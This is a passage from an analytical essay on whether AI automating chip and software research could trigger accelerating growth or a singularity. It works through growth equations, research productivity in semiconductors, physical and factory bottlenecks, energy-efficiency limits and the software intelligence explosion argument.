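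MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the assumption that AI will probably match human research within two decades, meaning that AI systems will collectively be able to do almost all the thinking that research requires. If AI could do only part of that thinking, the rest would become the bottleneck. They also assume that research effort grows in line with the number of AI researchers, and acknowledge that this is open to disagreement.

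Research also needs laboratories and physical work. The paper gives thinking a weight of 70 per cent and physical inputs 30 per cent, based on the share of wages in research spending. If physical inputs do not grow, its formula requires about 7,400 times as much thinking, close to its allowance of 10,000. The paper adds that AI could design better experiments, reuse old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. However, the formula assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. If thinking substitutes for equipment less easily than that, no number of AI researchers would be enough.

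Duplication is also hard to estimate for AI. According to research the paper cites, about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers occurs because a growing field has to hire less able people. Copies of an AI model are all equally able, so λ might be closer to 1 for them. But they may think so alike that they make the same discoveries and the same mistakes, which would lower λ.

The paper's most serious qualification is in a footnote that credits the economist Phil Trammell. In the main model, each tenfold increase in effort multiplies the rate of progress by the same factor. The footnote considers the case where each tenfold increase instead adds a fixed amount, because a growing share of the remaining work consists of experiments that must be done in sequence. That amount is about 2.6 percentage points of productivity growth, so a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises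 growth from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent a year, a 13-fold increase. This calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of research. The paper concedes that its case is no longer clear on these assumptions.

That growth rate would apply only at the end of the decade, when the AI workforce reached full size. With effort growing fivefold a year, the same formula gives about 70 years of progress in ten years, or about 35 if research also gets harder with a β of 2.4. Either would be far faster than anything in economic history. Testing which formula is more accurate is hard because both extrapolate from a period, 1930 to 2020, when the world's research effort grew roughly 20-fold.

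## What happens when the chips supply the researchers

MacAskill and Moorhouse got their supply of AI researchers by extrapolating outside trends in software and computing capacity. A model of a singularity has to make that supply depend on the technology that the researchers improve. Most such models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones, later one of Bloom's co-authors, published in 1995. Leaving out duplicated work, Bloom and colleagues use it in this form:

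growth rate of A = α × S ÷ A^β

A is the level of the technology, here the number of transistors per chip, and S is research effort. The constant α sets how much growth a unit of effort yields at the start. Dividing by A^β makes research less productive as the technology improves. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers keeps A growing at a constant percentage rate. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves each researcher's contribution to growth.

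The equation does not specify what determines S. Between 1971 and 2014, companies raised S by hiring more people. If AI systems running on the chips do the research, S rises with A, and the outcome depends on how strongly S responds to A.

### Why research productivity fell so fast in chips

Research productivity in this equation is α ÷ A^β, so it falls at β times the rate at which A grows. For chips, productivity fell 6.8 per cent a year while A grew 35 per cent, which gives a β of about 0.2. At this rounded value, each doubling of the transistor count takes about 15 per cent more research than the one before.

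A β of 0.2 is unusually low. In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 3.4 for the American economy as a whole, between 3.7 and 7.2 for wheat and corn, and around 1 to 2 for listed companies. Their only lower estimate is for one of their two measures of cotton yields, and research productivity rose on that measure.

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole because chips improved more than twenty times as fast. Each 1 per cent improvement in chips lowered research productivity by only about 0.2 per cent, compared with about 3.4 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in the economy's productivity. But chips improved by 35 per cent a year, so their research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year (0.2 × 35). The economy's productivity rises by about 1.5 per cent a year, so its research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year (3.4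 × 1.5).

Chips could keep improving rapidly because research effort grew quickly and their β is low, meaning that research gets harder only slowly as chips improve. When effort grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at the growth rate of effort divided by β. Research effort in the American economy has grown by 4.3 per cent a year since the 1930s. With a β of 3.4, that supports growth in A of 1.3 per cent a year. With the β of chips, it would have supported more than 20 per cent. The 18-fold fall in research productivity therefore reflects how much research the industry did more than how close it was to running out of ideas.

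The return to research, r, is 1 ÷ β, the number of times the transistor count doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. At 6.8 per cent a year, cumulative research effort doubles about every ten years. The transistor count doubled five times in ten years, so r is about 5.

The β of 0.2 already accounts for the help engineers got from computers. This help included chip-design tools, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives as an example of an earlier feedback loop. AI researchers would add to this loop only by doing work that still required people.

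### A fixed, a growing and a self-supplied workforce

The table applies the equation to three research workforces. In each case β is 0.2 and A initially grows by 35 per cent a year.

| Doubling of A | Fixed workforce | Workforce grows 7% a year | Workforce grows in proportion to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.1 years | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 2nd | 2.4 years | 2 years | 10 months |
| 3rd | 2.8 years | 2 years | 6 months |
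| 5th | 3.7 years | 2 years | 2 months |
| 10th | 7.4 years | 2 years | 4 days |
| Ten doublings in all | 43 years | 20 years | just under 3.6 years |

With a fixed workforce, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last because it requires 15 per cent more research, so progress keeps slowing but never stops.

If the research workforce grows by 7 per cent a year, it exactly offsets the fall in research productivity, and transistor density keeps growing exponentially. This is roughly what happened under Moore's law. The workforce only has to quadruple for density to double ten times, a rise of about a thousandfold.

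In the last column the workforce doubles whenever A does. Each doubling still takes 1.15 times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes 1.15 ÷ 2, or about 0.57 times as long. As in Yudkowsky's example, these shrinking intervals have a finite sum, and the formula reaches infinity after about 3.6 years.

The time at which such a model reaches infinity is not a predicted date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Ord (2026) doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. Physicists treat a singularity in a formula as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before that point, and Ord reads growth models the same way. He adds that a hyperbolic curve could fit for only a short time and still cover a very large range of capabilities.

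The range of improvement the formula describes depends on when it fails. The first three doublings take 2.9 of the 3.6 years, so all improvement beyond eightfold happens in the last eight months. If the formula failed eight months early, it would have described an eightfold gain in about three years, which used to take six.

The idea that machine researchers could speed up Moore's law predates the recent economic models. Ord credits the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff with using it in 1985, and the roboticist Hans Moravec with using it from 1999.

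### The time it takes to go round the loop

The last column of the table assumes that researchers benefit from each improvement the moment someone makes it. In practice, somebody has to design, make and install the new chips before any AI can run on them. Ord calls the time each loop takes the generation time. He shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks toward zero. Larger gains in each generation cannot make up for a fixed generation time, since only a finite number of generations can occur before any given date.

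That does not make growth slow. Suppose new chips reach the researchers once a year, and the workforce stays constant in between. With the same β and the same starting growth, A reaches the following multiples of its initial level:

| Years | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of A | 1.4 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 10.5 | 70 | 20,000 |

Growth here never becomes infinite, but it is faster than exponential because the yearly gain keeps rising, from 40 per cent in the first year to 280-fold in the sixth. Ord thinks this kind of growth has been neglected. In the usual equations, progress depends on some fixed power of A, and growth is either no faster than exponential or reaches infinity in a finite time. He gives other equations that produce growth between the two.

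A 280-fold gain in a year is no more believable than an infinite one, so assuming a fixed generation time is not enough to determine where the acceleration would end. The assumption mostly delays the acceleration. Under it, chips would be between four and eleven times as good as at the start after 3.6 years, when the continuous formula reaches infinity.

### How strongly research effort has to respond

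The workforce need not grow in full proportion to the chips. Suppose S grows as A^φ, so that a 1 per cent improvement in chips raises research effort by φ per cent. Substituting this into the equation gives

growth rate of A = α × A^(φ − β)

The growth rate rises with A if φ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if φ is smaller. Chips had a β of about 0.2 before 2015, so growth would accelerate if a doubling of A raised research effort by more than about 15 per cent. The whole economy has a β of 3.4, so a doubling would have to raise effort more than tenfold.

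*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) states this condition in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. The paper adds up the elasticities for every route by which a higher A raises the amount of new technology discovered per year, and acceleration requires a total above 1. In Jones's equation with fixed research effort, the total is 1 − β, which the paper describes as well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. But for the transistor count it is 0.8, so the loop through AI researchers would have to add only a little over 0.2.

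The condition also shows what is missing from Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, fully automating research is not enough. Automation raises φ, but β may still be larger.

The condition can also stop holding after it has been met, because both numbers can change. World population is probably the nearest historical parallel. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that, over the last million years, population had grown at a rate roughly proportional to its size. In his model, more people have more ideas, and better technology supports more people. Critics see a few jumps between steady growth rates in the record rather than continuous acceleration. Either way, population growth has slowed since the late 1960s while technology has kept improving, so better technology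 no longer makes the population grow faster.

### When machines do only part of the research

AI systems will probably do some of the work long before they can do all of it. Suppose that they can replace human researchers one for one, that they contribute 5 per cent of research effort at the start, and that their number rises in proportion to A while the number of people stays the same. A 1 per cent improvement in chips then raises total effort by 0.05 per cent, so φ is 0.05. That is less than 0.2, so growth slows at first.

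But machines do a larger share of the research as chips improve, and φ rises with that share. Growth falls from 35 per cent a year to about 30 per cent over the next five years. By then, chips are nearly five times as good and machines do a fifth of the research. From then on, φ exceeds β and growth speeds up. The growth figures from those five years would look like ordinary diminishing returns, and extrapolating from them would wrongly predict that growth would keep slowing.

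The result depends on β staying at 0.2 and on machines being able to take over any part of the job. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies a wider system in which several research sectors improve one another and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5 per cent automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. Automating 5 per cent of chip research would fall short of the level that chips alone required even before 2015, but acceleration in this model depends on the combined strength of all the feedback loops.

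### Density, prices and duplicated research

The worked cases assume that doubling the number of transistors doubles the number of AI researchers. But the number of researchers depends on how much computation a given budget buys, and transistors may no longer be getting cheaper. If their price has stopped falling, a fixed budget buys hardly any more researchers as density rises, except through faster speeds and lower power consumption. Counting only the effect of density, φ could already be close to zero.

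Letting A stand for price-performance avoids the problem. At a constant budget, doubling price-performance doubles the number of AI researchers by definition, so φ is 1 if they do all the research, leaving β as the uncertain quantity. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35 a year, which is equivalent to continuous growth of 30 per cent. If the research behind it grows at the old rate of 7 per cent a year, β is about 0.23, and if it grows by 15 per cent, β is 0.5. Research effort would have to grow by more than 30 per cent a year for β to exceed 1.

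Research effort at Intel, TSMC and ASML combined grew by only about 3 per cent a year between 2014 and 2024. This figure excludes chip designers such as Nvidia, whose research accounts for much of the gain in price-performance, so the true rate may be a good deal higher, though it seems unlikely to be above 30 per cent. The assumption that past returns will continue is the weaker part of this estimate, because some of the recent gains came from changes, such as shorter number formats, that designers cannot repeat for long.

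The result also depends on the starting growth rate. Density now doubles about every ten years, so it grows by 7 per cent a year instead of 35. Even if the number of researchers grew in proportion to density and β were still 0.2, the first doubling would take 7.6 years and the formula would diverge after 18. With a β of 0.5 it would diverge after 29 years, and with a β of 1 growth would never accelerate. The recent slowdown suggests that β has risen, so the figure of 3.6 years in the worked case no longer applies to the industry.

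Duplicated research weakens the effect of extra researchers, but it also lowers the estimate of β for chips, to about 0.15 with λ at ¾. The two corrections cancel, so φ must still exceed about 0.2. But doublings shorten more slowly, and the formula diverges after 4.7 years instead of 3.6.

Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional test for whether such a loop explodes, which compares a technology's growth rate with that of its research inputs. Chips easily meet this test, because transistor density has grown by 35 per cent a year and research inputs by only 6.8 per cent. But the test assumes that extra researchers will be as useful in a sudden expansion as they were in a gradual one, and Bloom and colleagues doubt this.

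If λ was 1 in the past but fell to ½ during a rapid expansion, the corrections would no longer cancel. Growth would accelerate only if research effort had a φ above 0.4, and if the workforce grew in full proportion to A, the formula would diverge after 9.5 years. With these numbers, limits on parallel research would delay the acceleration by about six years but not prevent it.

### How a fixed input ends the acceleration

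Research also needs inputs that better chips do not supply. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily researchers can replace them. Suppose these inputs are fixed and have a weight of 30 per cent, the weight that MacAskill and Moorhouse give to physical inputs, while machine researchers have the remaining 70 per cent and grow in proportion to A.

If σ is 1, a 1 per cent rise in the number of researchers raises effective research by 0.7 per cent, however many there are already. So φ stays at 0.7, well above 0.2, and the fixed input never stops the acceleration.

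If σ is below 1, each additional researcher adds less than the last, and total effort approaches a ceiling. When σ is ½, the arithmetic is the same as for the program that took 100 minutes to run. If 30 of those minutes cannot be shortened, the program becomes only 3.3 times as fast even when the other 70 are cut to zero. The next table shows how sensitive the outcome is to σ, with β again at 0.2.

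| σ | Largest possible rise in research effort | Improvement in chips when growth stops accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.5 | 3.3-fold | 9-fold |
| 0.8 | 123-fold | 7,600-fold |
| 1 | no limit | never |

If σ is below 1, the acceleration eventually ends. With a σ of 0.8, chips would become thousands of times better before that happened, while with a σ of 0.25 the acceleration would end after a single doubling. Proponents and sceptics can therefore agree that there are bottlenecks and still expect very different amounts of progress.

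In the middle case, where σ is ½, growth rises from 35 per cent a year to a peak of about 60 per cent after four and a half years, when chips are nine times as good. Growth then starts to slow, because research effort is close to its ceiling and the work keeps getting harder. It drops back below 35 per cent about twelve years from the start. By then chips have improved about 400-fold, compared with about 77-fold at a steady 35 per cent.

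Automation can raise the ceiling by reducing the share of the work that depends on the fixed input. With σ at ½, cutting that share from 30 to 3 per cent raises the ceiling from 3.3-fold to 33-fold. This is why Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. Their conclusion would not hold if some necessary task could not be automated at all. Cunningham and colleagues mention that AI agents may lack the "taste" to choose good research questions, in which case human labour would remain scarce. In chip research, factories and physical experiments are more obvious candidates for a lasting bottleneck.

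### Harder doublings in less time

In the worked case with a self-supplied workforce, each doubling takes 15 per cent more research than the one before but 43 per cent less time. This contradicts a blog version of Thorstad's argument, in which he wrote that if each doubling of intelligence is harder to achieve than the last, the doublings will come more and more slowly, even if self-improving AI does all the research. Critics of the post made the same objection, pointing out that ordinary models of economic growth can accelerate without limit even though ideas keep getting harder to find.

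Thorstad's published paper does not depend on this inference, since diminishing returns are only one of its five reasons for doubt. The inference is also correct whenever φ is below β, which includes every case with a fixed number of machine researchers. Its error is to infer how long a task takes from how difficult it is, without accounting for the number of researchers working on it.

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) distinguishes recursive self-improvement from accelerating progress. Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, reserves the first term for a series of systems in which each can make a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor, or a larger one with the same resources. The self-supplied workforce does not meet this definition, since each doubling takes more work than the last. Progress still accelerates because the resources grow faster than the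 work. He expects that this could happen in AI development if machines take over tasks where people are the bottleneck. Each improvement might then require more total computation but take less time.

A defender of Thorstad can also reply that fast growth is not the same as accelerating growth. Some economic models with incomplete automation give growth up to ten times as fast as in today's richest countries. If growth jumps to that rate and stays there, it is exponential, which is not enough for the singularity hypothesis. Similarly, when σ is ½, growth accelerates for several years but never reaches twice its starting rate.

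In these equations, a better chip provides more researchers, or faster ones, but each has the same ability as before. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and notes that nobody has yet modelled an intelligence explosion this way. He thinks the models may still give a lower bound, because AI systems could also spend some effort making themselves more intelligent, and would presumably do so when it was worthwhile. Whether a thousand times as much research labour would produce a machine far beyond human intelligence depends on how hard it is to increase intelligence, which the record of transistor density does not measure.

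## Factories, experiments and physical limits as brakes on faster chip progress

Chip engineers have to run test wafers through machines that take months to arrive, and a new manufacturing process needs a factory before anyone can buy the chips. If AI made researchers plentiful, the scarce inputs would be equipment and factories.

### Eight years from the laboratory to the factory

TSMC's 2 nm process, N2, is a good example because it introduced a new kind of transistor. In the previous kind, the channel stood up from the silicon like a fin, with the gate on its sides and top. In N2, the channel is a stack of thin silicon sheets and the gate surrounds each sheet, so it can shut off the current more completely. IBM, Samsung and GlobalFoundries presented such transistors in 2017. TSMC began work on its 2 nm process in 2019, started trial production in 2024 and reached mass production in late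 2025.

| Stage | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| IBM's laboratory transistors to TSMC's mass production | 8 years |
| TSMC's own development of N2 | 6 years |
| Trial production to mass production | 1 to 1.5 years |
| Building a chip factory in Taiwan | just under 2 years |
| Obtaining and installing a new type of lithography machine | 1 to 2 years |
| One wafer's passage through an advanced factory | 3 to 5 months |

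The stages overlap, since TSMC built its factories while it was still developing the process. John VerWey of Georgetown University calculated the construction figure in 2021 by averaging three decades of projects. The wafer figure comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body.

The time in the last row sets the pace of much of the research. Engineers change a step, send wafers through the factory, measure the result and decide what to change next. At four months per pass, they can complete only 18 consecutive passes in six years. Companies learn more in this time by trying different settings on different wafers, moving urgent wafers to the front of the queue, and testing a few steps without completing the chip. But a change to one step can cause a fault that appears only in the finished circuit, so some full passes are unavoidable.

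Raising the share of working chips takes many wafers and many months. A defect that ruins one chip in a thousand usually stays hidden until the factory has made thousands of chips.

Research laboratories also wait for machines. The Belgian research centre imec, where chipmakers and equipment suppliers work on future processes, announced a pilot line for technology beyond 2 nm in May 2024. imec says it signed an agreement with ASML in March 2025 to install the newest High-NA lithography machine. *imec opens NanoIC pilot line to drive innovation in sub-2 nm SoC* reports that a 2,000-square-metre cleanroom extension was ready for the equipment and that the machine was due in mid-March 2026, a year after the agreement and nearly two years after the announcement. Engineers then need months to install the machine.

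Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* identifies the rate at which laboratories can run experiments as the most likely limit on automating chip research, robotics and biomedical research. Better thinking could still reduce the number of experiments needed. If AI had halved the number of passes that TSMC's N2 process needed, and development time had fallen in proportion, development would have taken three years instead of six. Eliminating nearly all the passes would have saved less time than one might expect, because TSMC would still have needed a factory.

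### How much of the research budget pays for people

The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics surveys companies about their research spending. Its *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others* reports that American semiconductor manufacturers spent $47.4 billion on R&D in 2021, including $31.1 billion (66 per cent) on labour. Makers of chip machinery spent $5.3 billion, including $3.1 billion (58 per cent) on labour.

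The remaining 34 and 42 per cent cover equipment and test wafers, but also software, rent and all other costs, and the figures do not break these down. NCSES separately counts $5.0 billion that chipmakers invested in buildings, equipment and software for research. Adding this sum lowers labour's share to 59 per cent, but probably counts some equipment twice, because R&D costs normally include depreciation.

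These shares probably understate how much research on density depends on equipment. American chip companies do a lot of circuit design, which needs mostly people and computers, while TSMC does most of its process research in Taiwan. Some of the labour is also physical, with technicians making up 43 per cent of R&D staff at American machinery makers, compared with 11 per cent at chipmakers. If technicians and researchers were paid alike, researchers would account for about 33 per cent of the machinery makers' research costs (58 × 0.57). The true share is likely somewhat higher, because researchers usually earn more.

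The implications of these shares depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 1, research effort rises by between 0.33 and 0.66 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in machine researchers. This whole range is above the 0.2 required for acceleration in transistor counts before 2015. If σ is ½, the shares matter a great deal. The table assumes that machine researchers grow in proportion to chip technology, all other inputs stay fixed, and β is still 0.2.

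| Share of research that machines cannot supply | Largest possible rise in effort | Improvement in chips when growth peaks | Peak growth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% (chipmakers, all costs except labour) | 2.9-fold | 8-fold | 1.6 times |
| 42% (machinery makers, all costs except labour) | 2.4-fold | 5.5-fold | 1.4 times |
| 67% (machinery makers, counting other staff as physical input) | 1.5-fold | 2-fold | 1.04 times |

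The last row shows hardly any acceleration, but companies need not keep their equipment fixed. If machine researchers cost almost nothing, a chipmaker could spend its whole existing research budget on the other inputs and buy 2.9 times as much of them. The ceiling on research effort would then rise from 2.9-fold to nearly ninefold. Reaching it would take years because suppliers would have to build the extra equipment.

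Thinking can also make each experiment more useful. Keren Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, a maker of etching machines, tested this in 2023 with a simulated process for etching a hole. Engineers and algorithms chose settings such as gas flows and pressure, and paid a nominal price for each test. The best engineer spent $105,000 to reach the target. Algorithms working alone reached it for less in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts, because they wasted tests on settings that an engineer would have ruled out. When the engineer made the early choices and an algorithm made the fine adjustments, the cost fell by about half.

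If that saving carried over to all chip research, each machine and wafer would support twice as much research and the ceilings in the table would double. One simulated step is weak evidence for that, since a whole process has more than a thousand steps and many of them interact. On the other hand, the algorithms had no knowledge of chemistry or physics, which a capable AI would have.

### Better designs on an existing process

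Nvidia can improve a chip without TSMC developing a new process. A new design needs new masks and a few months of manufacturing, but the factory and most of its machines stay the same. Nearly all design work happens on computers, so AI can take it over more easily than process research. Most of the well-known results from AI in chip development so far are in design.

The most disputed of them concerns layout. Engineers must decide where each block of circuits should sit on a chip, and a poor arrangement lengthens the wires, which slows the chip and wastes power. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* in 2021 that a system trained by trial and error could place the large blocks in under six hours. They said its layouts matched or beat those of human engineers, who needed months. Google later named the system AlphaChip and has used it for several generations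 of its own AI chips.

In 2023, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, reconstructed the unreleased parts of Google's method and found that an older optimization technique and a commercial tool generally did better. Google's researchers replied that the San Diego team had not trained the system on earlier layouts and had used far less computing power. Igor Markov, whose employer Synopsys sells competing design tools, argued that Google's original comparisons were unsound. *Nature* investigated, and in 2024 published an addendum by the Google team and did not retract the paper.

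The dispute persists partly because outsiders cannot examine the layouts of Google's chips. Google reports that AlphaChip shortened the wires in the blocks it placed by 3.2, 4.5 and 6.2 per cent in three successive generations of chips, compared with human layouts. Even if these figures are accurate, the improvements are modest. The time AlphaChip saves engineers could matter more, because it lets a company try more designs before each deadline.

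Other results are less contested but cover small parts of a chip. Nvidia reported in 2022 that its H100 generation contained nearly 13,000 copies of arithmetic circuits designed by AI. In its tests, one AI-designed adder was as fast as a commercial tool's version and took up 25 per cent less area. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, found unnecessary bits in a circuit for multiplying matrices. Google's engineers confirmed that the simpler circuit worked and planned to use it in a future chip.

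Verification, or checking that a design does what it should, takes up a large part of most projects. Siemens and the Wilson Research Group survey the industry every two years, and in 2024 only 14 per cent of projects reported a first version good enough for production, the lowest share in about two decades. Designs had become more complex, so the tools may have improved, but not enough to keep up. Each failure requires a new set of masks and another few months in the factory, and AI that caught more errors before manufacturing would save that time.

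AI is also used to prepare masks. Light blurs the finest features, so engineers distort the pattern on the mask until it prints the intended shape, which takes an enormous amount of computation. Nvidia announced in 2023 that its graphics processors could do this 40 times as fast as conventional processors, cutting a two-week job to one night. TSMC put the software into production the following year. Most of the gain came from the hardware, and Nvidia credited AI methods with a further doubling of speed. Faster computation shortens mask preparation, but processing the wafers still takes months.

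Gains of this kind cannot continue indefinitely with the same transistors, because every circuit has a smallest and most efficient form. Once designers approach that form, further gains depend on process research, which is slower.

### Better chips and more chips

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes improving chips from making more of them. In its chip-technology loop, AI does all the thinking for research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the same number of factories produces better chips. In its chip-production loop, AI and robots also mine the materials and build and run the factories, so the number of chips grows. Forethought expects AI software research to be automated first, then chip technology, and chip production last because it needs capable robots.

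Forethought estimates that getting new technology into existing factories takes months. Producing a large stock of the new chips takes many months more, and building new factories takes years. Forethought therefore considers it very unlikely that AI would go from human level to superintelligence in hours or days, as some early writers imagined.

Forethought gives the chip-technology loop about a 65 per cent chance of accelerating by itself after full automation, and the chip-production loop about 80 per cent. It calls both estimates very rough, and they leave out regulation and conflict. The chip-technology estimate relies mainly on the historical record, in which each doubling of research inputs brought about five doublings of computing per dollar. Those inputs included equipment as well as researchers. If people account for 66 per cent of the inputs and σ is 1, doubling the researchers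 alone would bring about 3.3 doublings, well above the one doubling that acceleration requires. If σ is below 1, the loop could stall after a few doublings.

The argument behind the production estimate is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which gives steady exponential growth, and any improvement in the robots accelerates that growth. The argument is sound if robots can do every job in the supply chain and raw materials do not become much harder to extract. On raw materials, Forethought replies that innovation has so far more than made up for scarcity.

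Forethought also argues that the slowest kinds of research need not determine the overall pace. Nvidia can often send a new design to the factory without delay, whereas ASML must first build its advances into new machines, and basic materials science takes longer still. AI would automate the fast work first, and that progress would help speed up the slow work. Forethought adds that materials science contributes only a small part of the gains. This is truer of recent years, when AI chips improved mostly through design, than of the decades when most progress came from smaller transistors.

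In the most gradual of its three scenarios, neither software nor chip technology is enough to accelerate AI progress. AI then advances at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 until growing chip production speeds it up, and the doubling time eventually falls to months or less. This would be a kind of singularity, but it would come after years of industrial construction.

### Atoms, heat and the energy of a computation

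Many predicted limits have turned out to apply only to a particular device. In *Ultra Large Scale Integration and Beyond*, the electrical engineer James Meindl ranked the limits on chips in five levels, from laws of nature through materials, devices and circuits to systems. Only the laws of nature are fixed. When he wrote, the finest commercial features measured about 2,000 nm. He calculated that leakage would keep transistors in ordinary logic from shrinking below about 200 nm in length, at least with conservative designs, and expected optical lithography to reach its limit at 500 to 750 nm in the early 1990s. Chipmakers had passed both marks by about 2000.

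Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* argues that transistors will probably stop shrinking by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7 nm, about the width of three silicon atoms. The practical limit may come much sooner, because electrons leak through very thin barriers. Soft Machines describes an industry roadmap in which density doubles once more and can then increase only through extra layers.

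Extra layers make heat harder to remove. Ten layers that each used as much power as a single layer does today would push ten times as much heat through the same surface. Liquid cooling inside the chip could carry some of it away. If cooling can't remove the rest, either each operation has to use less energy or many of the transistors have to stay idle, so energy efficiency limits how much computing a denser chip can do.

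In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how much more energy-efficient processors can become using CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all of them. They calculated one bound from the energy lost in a chip's wires and another by adding up the main energy uses of a processor designed purely for efficiency. Together these gave a maximum of about 4.7 quadrillion four-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the level of processors at the time, with a range from 50 to 1,000 times. Efficiency has improved about a quadrillion-fold, or 50 doublings, since the first electronic computers of the 1940s. A further 200-fold gain would add between seven and eight doublings.

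A different technology could go further, until it reached Landauer's limit. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit must release a minimum amount of heat, so a joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits at room temperature. Forethought calculates that an operation that turns two eight-bit numbers into one erases at least eight bits, and about ten with the intermediate steps. That allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times as many as the 10¹³ that chips performed in 2025.

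The number of lost bits is uncertain, and so is the distance to the limit. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) calculated that if efficiency kept doubling every 1.57 years, as it had from 1946 to 2009, it would reach Landauer's limit within 15 to 60 years. The 15-year estimate assumes that every transistor in a processor discards a bit in every cycle.

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. A reversible computer, whose inputs can always be reconstructed from its outputs, loses none, and known physics sets no minimum energy for its computations. In practice, its circuits have to switch slowly to save energy and need extra parts to preserve information, so the same amount of computing takes more chips.

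| Published estimate | Remaining improvement | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Density, industry roadmap, before adding more layers | 2-fold | 1 |
| Energy efficiency with CMOS, low estimate | 50-fold | 5 to 6 |
| Energy efficiency with CMOS, central estimate | 200-fold | 7 to 8 |
| Energy efficiency with CMOS, high estimate | 1,000-fold | 10 |
| Energy efficiency up to Landauer's limit | 3 million-fold | 21 to 22 |
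| Reversible computing | no known limit | unknown |

The central estimate for CMOS is the most useful for the next decade or two, since no rival technology is ready to replace it.

### Accelerating toward a limit

Progress can accelerate even if the total improvement is limited. Suppose efficiency can rise 200-fold, the number of machine researchers grows in proportion to efficiency, and β is 0.2. Suppose also that the growth rate falls in proportion to the room left, so that halfway to the limit it is half what the equation would otherwise give. The growth rate then rises until efficiency has increased 89-fold and falls after that, so growth is accelerating for about six and a half of the seven to eight doublings.

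The limit has so little effect at first because each doubling covers twice the distance of the one before. After four doublings, efficiency is 16 times its starting level but only 8 per cent of the way to 200. The limit slows growth sooner when the loop is weaker. If φ exceeds β by only 0.1, growth peaks when efficiency has risen 18-fold, after about four doublings.

The limit restricts what the acceleration can achieve. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors per chip rose 200-fold about every 15 years. If machine researchers achieved the same gain in five years, using up all the remaining room in CMOS, they would progress three times as fast as the industry did at its best, but would then have to stop or switch to another technology. The singularity hypothesis requires much more progress than this, whether from a successor to CMOS, better software or far more chips.

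Physics leaves a lot of room for more chips. Forethought estimates that AI chips could use about 300,000 times as much energy as they do now if AI took a hundred times its present share of electricity and solar power multiplied the energy supply by 3,000. That is about 18 doublings, which would take 36 years if each round of factory building doubled production and took two years, as it does today. Accelerating progress through chip production would therefore require robots that build factories much faster than people do.

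## Whether AI could accelerate on software alone, with a fixed stock of chips

A company can try a new way of training an AI model by changing a program and running it on chips it already owns, whereas a new chip process needs test wafers, machines and a factory before anyone can use the chips. Some proponents have therefore moved their argument from chips to software. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, observe that sceptics often ask whether machines could build better chips fast enough. In a software intelligence explosion, AI would improve AI programs faster and faster with the same stock of chips, so progress would not depend on how quickly factories could produce better ones.

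Eth and Davidson use "software" to mean everything about an AI system except its hardware, including the training method, the data and the programs that let a model use tools. They assume an AI system that can do every task in AI research. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so they expect that a company could run many millions of copies of such a system on the chips it had just used for training. If one copy found a way to halve the computation each copy needs, the company could run twice as many. In the growth equation, this means research effort is proportional to algorithmic efficiency (φ is 1).

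Software has also improved faster than chips. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed accuracy fell 44-fold. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months, compared with two years for the number of transistors per chip.

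Software progress has its own delay, because training each new model can take months. As Ord showed for chips, growth cannot run away if each cycle of improvement takes a fixed time. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also shorten training. But a company that halves the computation needed for a training run has to divide that gain between finishing sooner and training a better model.

### The return to software research

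Whether progress speeds up depends on the return to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

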